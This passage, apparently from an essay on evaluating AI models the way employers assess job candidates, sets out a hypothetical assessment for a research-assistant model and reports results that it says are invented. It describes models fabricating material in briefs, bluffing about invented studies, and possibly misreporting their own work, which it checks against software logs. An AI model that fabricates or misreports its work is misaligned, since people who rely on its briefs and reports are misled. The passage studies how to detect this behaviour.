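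Despite the name, this is mainly a work-sample test. The part most like an interview tests judgement. Mollick described a doubtful business idea, delivering guacamole by drone, and had several models rate it from 1 to 10, ten times each. Each model's ratings were fairly consistent, but some models rated the idea much higher than others. At the time, Grok's ratings were high, while those from GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 were lower.

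This shows that the choice of model can affect the advice a company gets, but not which model gives better advice, because a model can be consistently wrong. To find out, the company could ask the models to rate past proposals whose results it knows but they do not, then compare the ratings with those results.

A reader replying on One Useful Thing suggests skipping the invented scenarios and giving some employees two or three models to use for a month. This would include the vague requests and false starts of normal work. But employees' opinions after a month could still reflect the models' reputations and style. The trial would be more informative if the company also checked a random sample of the work.

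### An assessment for a research assistant

Suppose a policy team wants a model to read studies the team supplies and write two-page briefs answering staff questions. In its job analysis, the team identifies four main tasks: finding the relevant studies, copying figures correctly, noticing when studies disagree, and admitting when the evidence is missing. The team decides that a brief is usable if it needs only light editing and contains no material fabrication, meaning an invention that is seriously misleading.

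| Part | What the model does | What a good result would show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalised questions | Answers 100 factual questions on the team's subject, losing 3 points for each error | It knows the subject and holds back weak guesses | Whether it can apply what it knows |
| Foils | Describes 60 invented studies and methods, mixed with 60 obscure real ones | It can tell unfamiliar sources from real ones | Whether it misreports sources it has been given |
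| Structured interview | Explains six research problems, then applies each explanation to a new case | Its understanding carries over to new cases | Whether it does the same without step-by-step questions |
| Verified work sample | Writes briefs for 40 past requests | It can do this work under test conditions | Whether it does as well on everyday requests |

The supplied studies don't contain the answer to ten of the 40 requests, and a model has to say so to write a good brief. Specialists grade the briefs without knowing which model wrote them, and check the figures and citations against the studies. They also compare the model's account of its work with the software's log. If the team uses model judges for the interview, it can follow Contreras, who did not let judges rate models from their own developer.

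Before testing, the team sets one hurdle, which allows material fabrications in no more than two of the 40 briefs. It also sets weights of 70% for usable briefs, 20% for the application questions in the interview, and 10% for the net score on the penalised questions. The foils have no weight because a model can learn to recognise them, but the team uses them to decide where to look for problems.

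The results below are invented.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalised questions, right / wrong | 74 / 20 | 62 / 8 | 45 / 3 |
| Net score | 14 | 38 | 36 |
| Foils claimed | 40% | 8% | 3% |
| Obscure real items described correctly | 65% | 60% | 35% |
| Interview score, explanation | 95% | 80% | 70% |
| Interview score, application | 60% | 75% | 80% |
| Usable briefs, out of 40 | 32 | 28 | 24 |
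| Briefs with a material fabrication | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Weighted total | 69.4 | 67.8 | 61.6 |

Model A gives the best explanations and has the highest total, but it fails the hurdle. Although it wrote the most usable briefs, staff would have to check all 40 to find the five that contained invented material. Its responses to the foils and the gap between its explanations and applications also suggest bluffing. Under its rules, the team should choose Model B.

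Chance could have affected this outcome. A model that fabricates something in 5% of its briefs over the long run would fail the hurdle about 32% of the time, and one that does so in 10% would pass about 22% of the time. B leads C by only four briefs, roughly one standard error. The team should test both on more requests if the choice between them matters.

The team should also decide in advance how to handle conflicting results:

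- If a model interviews well but writes poor briefs, the briefs should count for more because they are closer to the job. The team should first check the log for a technical fault, such as a file that would not open.
- If a model writes good briefs but interviews badly, the requests may be too similar or the model may have seen them before. New requests on different topics would test both explanations.
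- If a model claims many foils but its briefs contain no fabrications, the supplied studies may be keeping it accurate. The team should add more requests that the studies can't answer.
- If a model knows little but writes good briefs, the job may not require much background knowledge, and the team should consider dropping the penalised questions from later assessments.

The team should also limit its conclusions to what it tested. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026) argues that claims about competence at work should be no broader than the evidence behind them. Success on this assessment would support using the model to summarise studies it is given, but not to search the web for studies.

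### Checking the assessment against later work

To find out whether the assessment works, the team needs results from real use. Suppose it adopts model B and draws ten real requests at random each week for three months. Specialists grade B's briefs without knowing its test scores, and record how many are usable, how many contain fabrications and how long each brief takes to correct.

The team can also run the rejected models, A and C, on the same requests. An employer can't do this with rejected applicants, which is why range restriction is such a problem in hiring research. Running the two models costs little, but grading their briefs takes as long as grading B's.

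Three models are still too few to validate the assessment by comparing rankings. A useless assessment would put three models in the right order by chance one time in six. Even with 25 models, an observed correlation of 0.40 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.01 to 0.69. The true uncertainty is greater when several models come from the same developer, because they may share training data and weaknesses. Desai and colleagues allow for this by resampling whole families of models instead of single models. Gevers and Daelemans also predict each family's results using only the other families. Both methods give a more realistic estimate of the uncertainty, but neither can make up for too little data.

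A team with few models can instead test whether the assessment predicts how each model's performance differs between kinds of work. For example, it could divide the requests by topic and check whether B writes fewer usable briefs on the topics where it did worse on the work sample. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) develops a broader version of this idea, rating tasks by the abilities they demand and using the ratings to predict whether a model will succeed on new tasks.

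The team can use the same records to check whether each part of the assessment improves on predictions made from the other parts (incremental validity). The team first uses the work-sample results alone to predict which real briefs will contain fabrications, then adds the foil results by topic. If they do not improve predictions for requests the team left out when fitting the statistical model, the foils add work without helping with this choice. Fabrications may be too rare to settle this in three months, so the team should not drop a part after one inconclusive comparison.

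### Copies, updates and leaked tests

Unlike an employer who hires one person who bluffs, a company that chooses a model may run thousands of copies of it, and they can all make the same mistake. Taking the majority answer from several copies reduces random errors but not errors the copies share. A check by a person or a different developer's model is more independent, although models from different developers can still make similar mistakes.

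A model's results also depend on its instructions, tools and limits. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes cybersecurity tests in which performance kept rising as models used more tokens, up to 50 million. The team should therefore treat the whole setup as the candidate and test it as staff will use it. It should record the model version, instructions and spending limit, and repeat a smaller set of tasks whenever one of them changes. Running a few fixed tasks each week may reveal updates that the developer doesn't announce.

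The model may also have trained on the test items. Bean and colleagues recommend keeping some items private and checking for contamination. At each assessment, the policy team can add new requests from its recent work and compare the model's results on them with its results on older requests of similar difficulty. If a new version of B writes usable briefs for 80% of the old requests but only 60% of the new ones, the old requests may have leaked, and the team should rely on the 60%.
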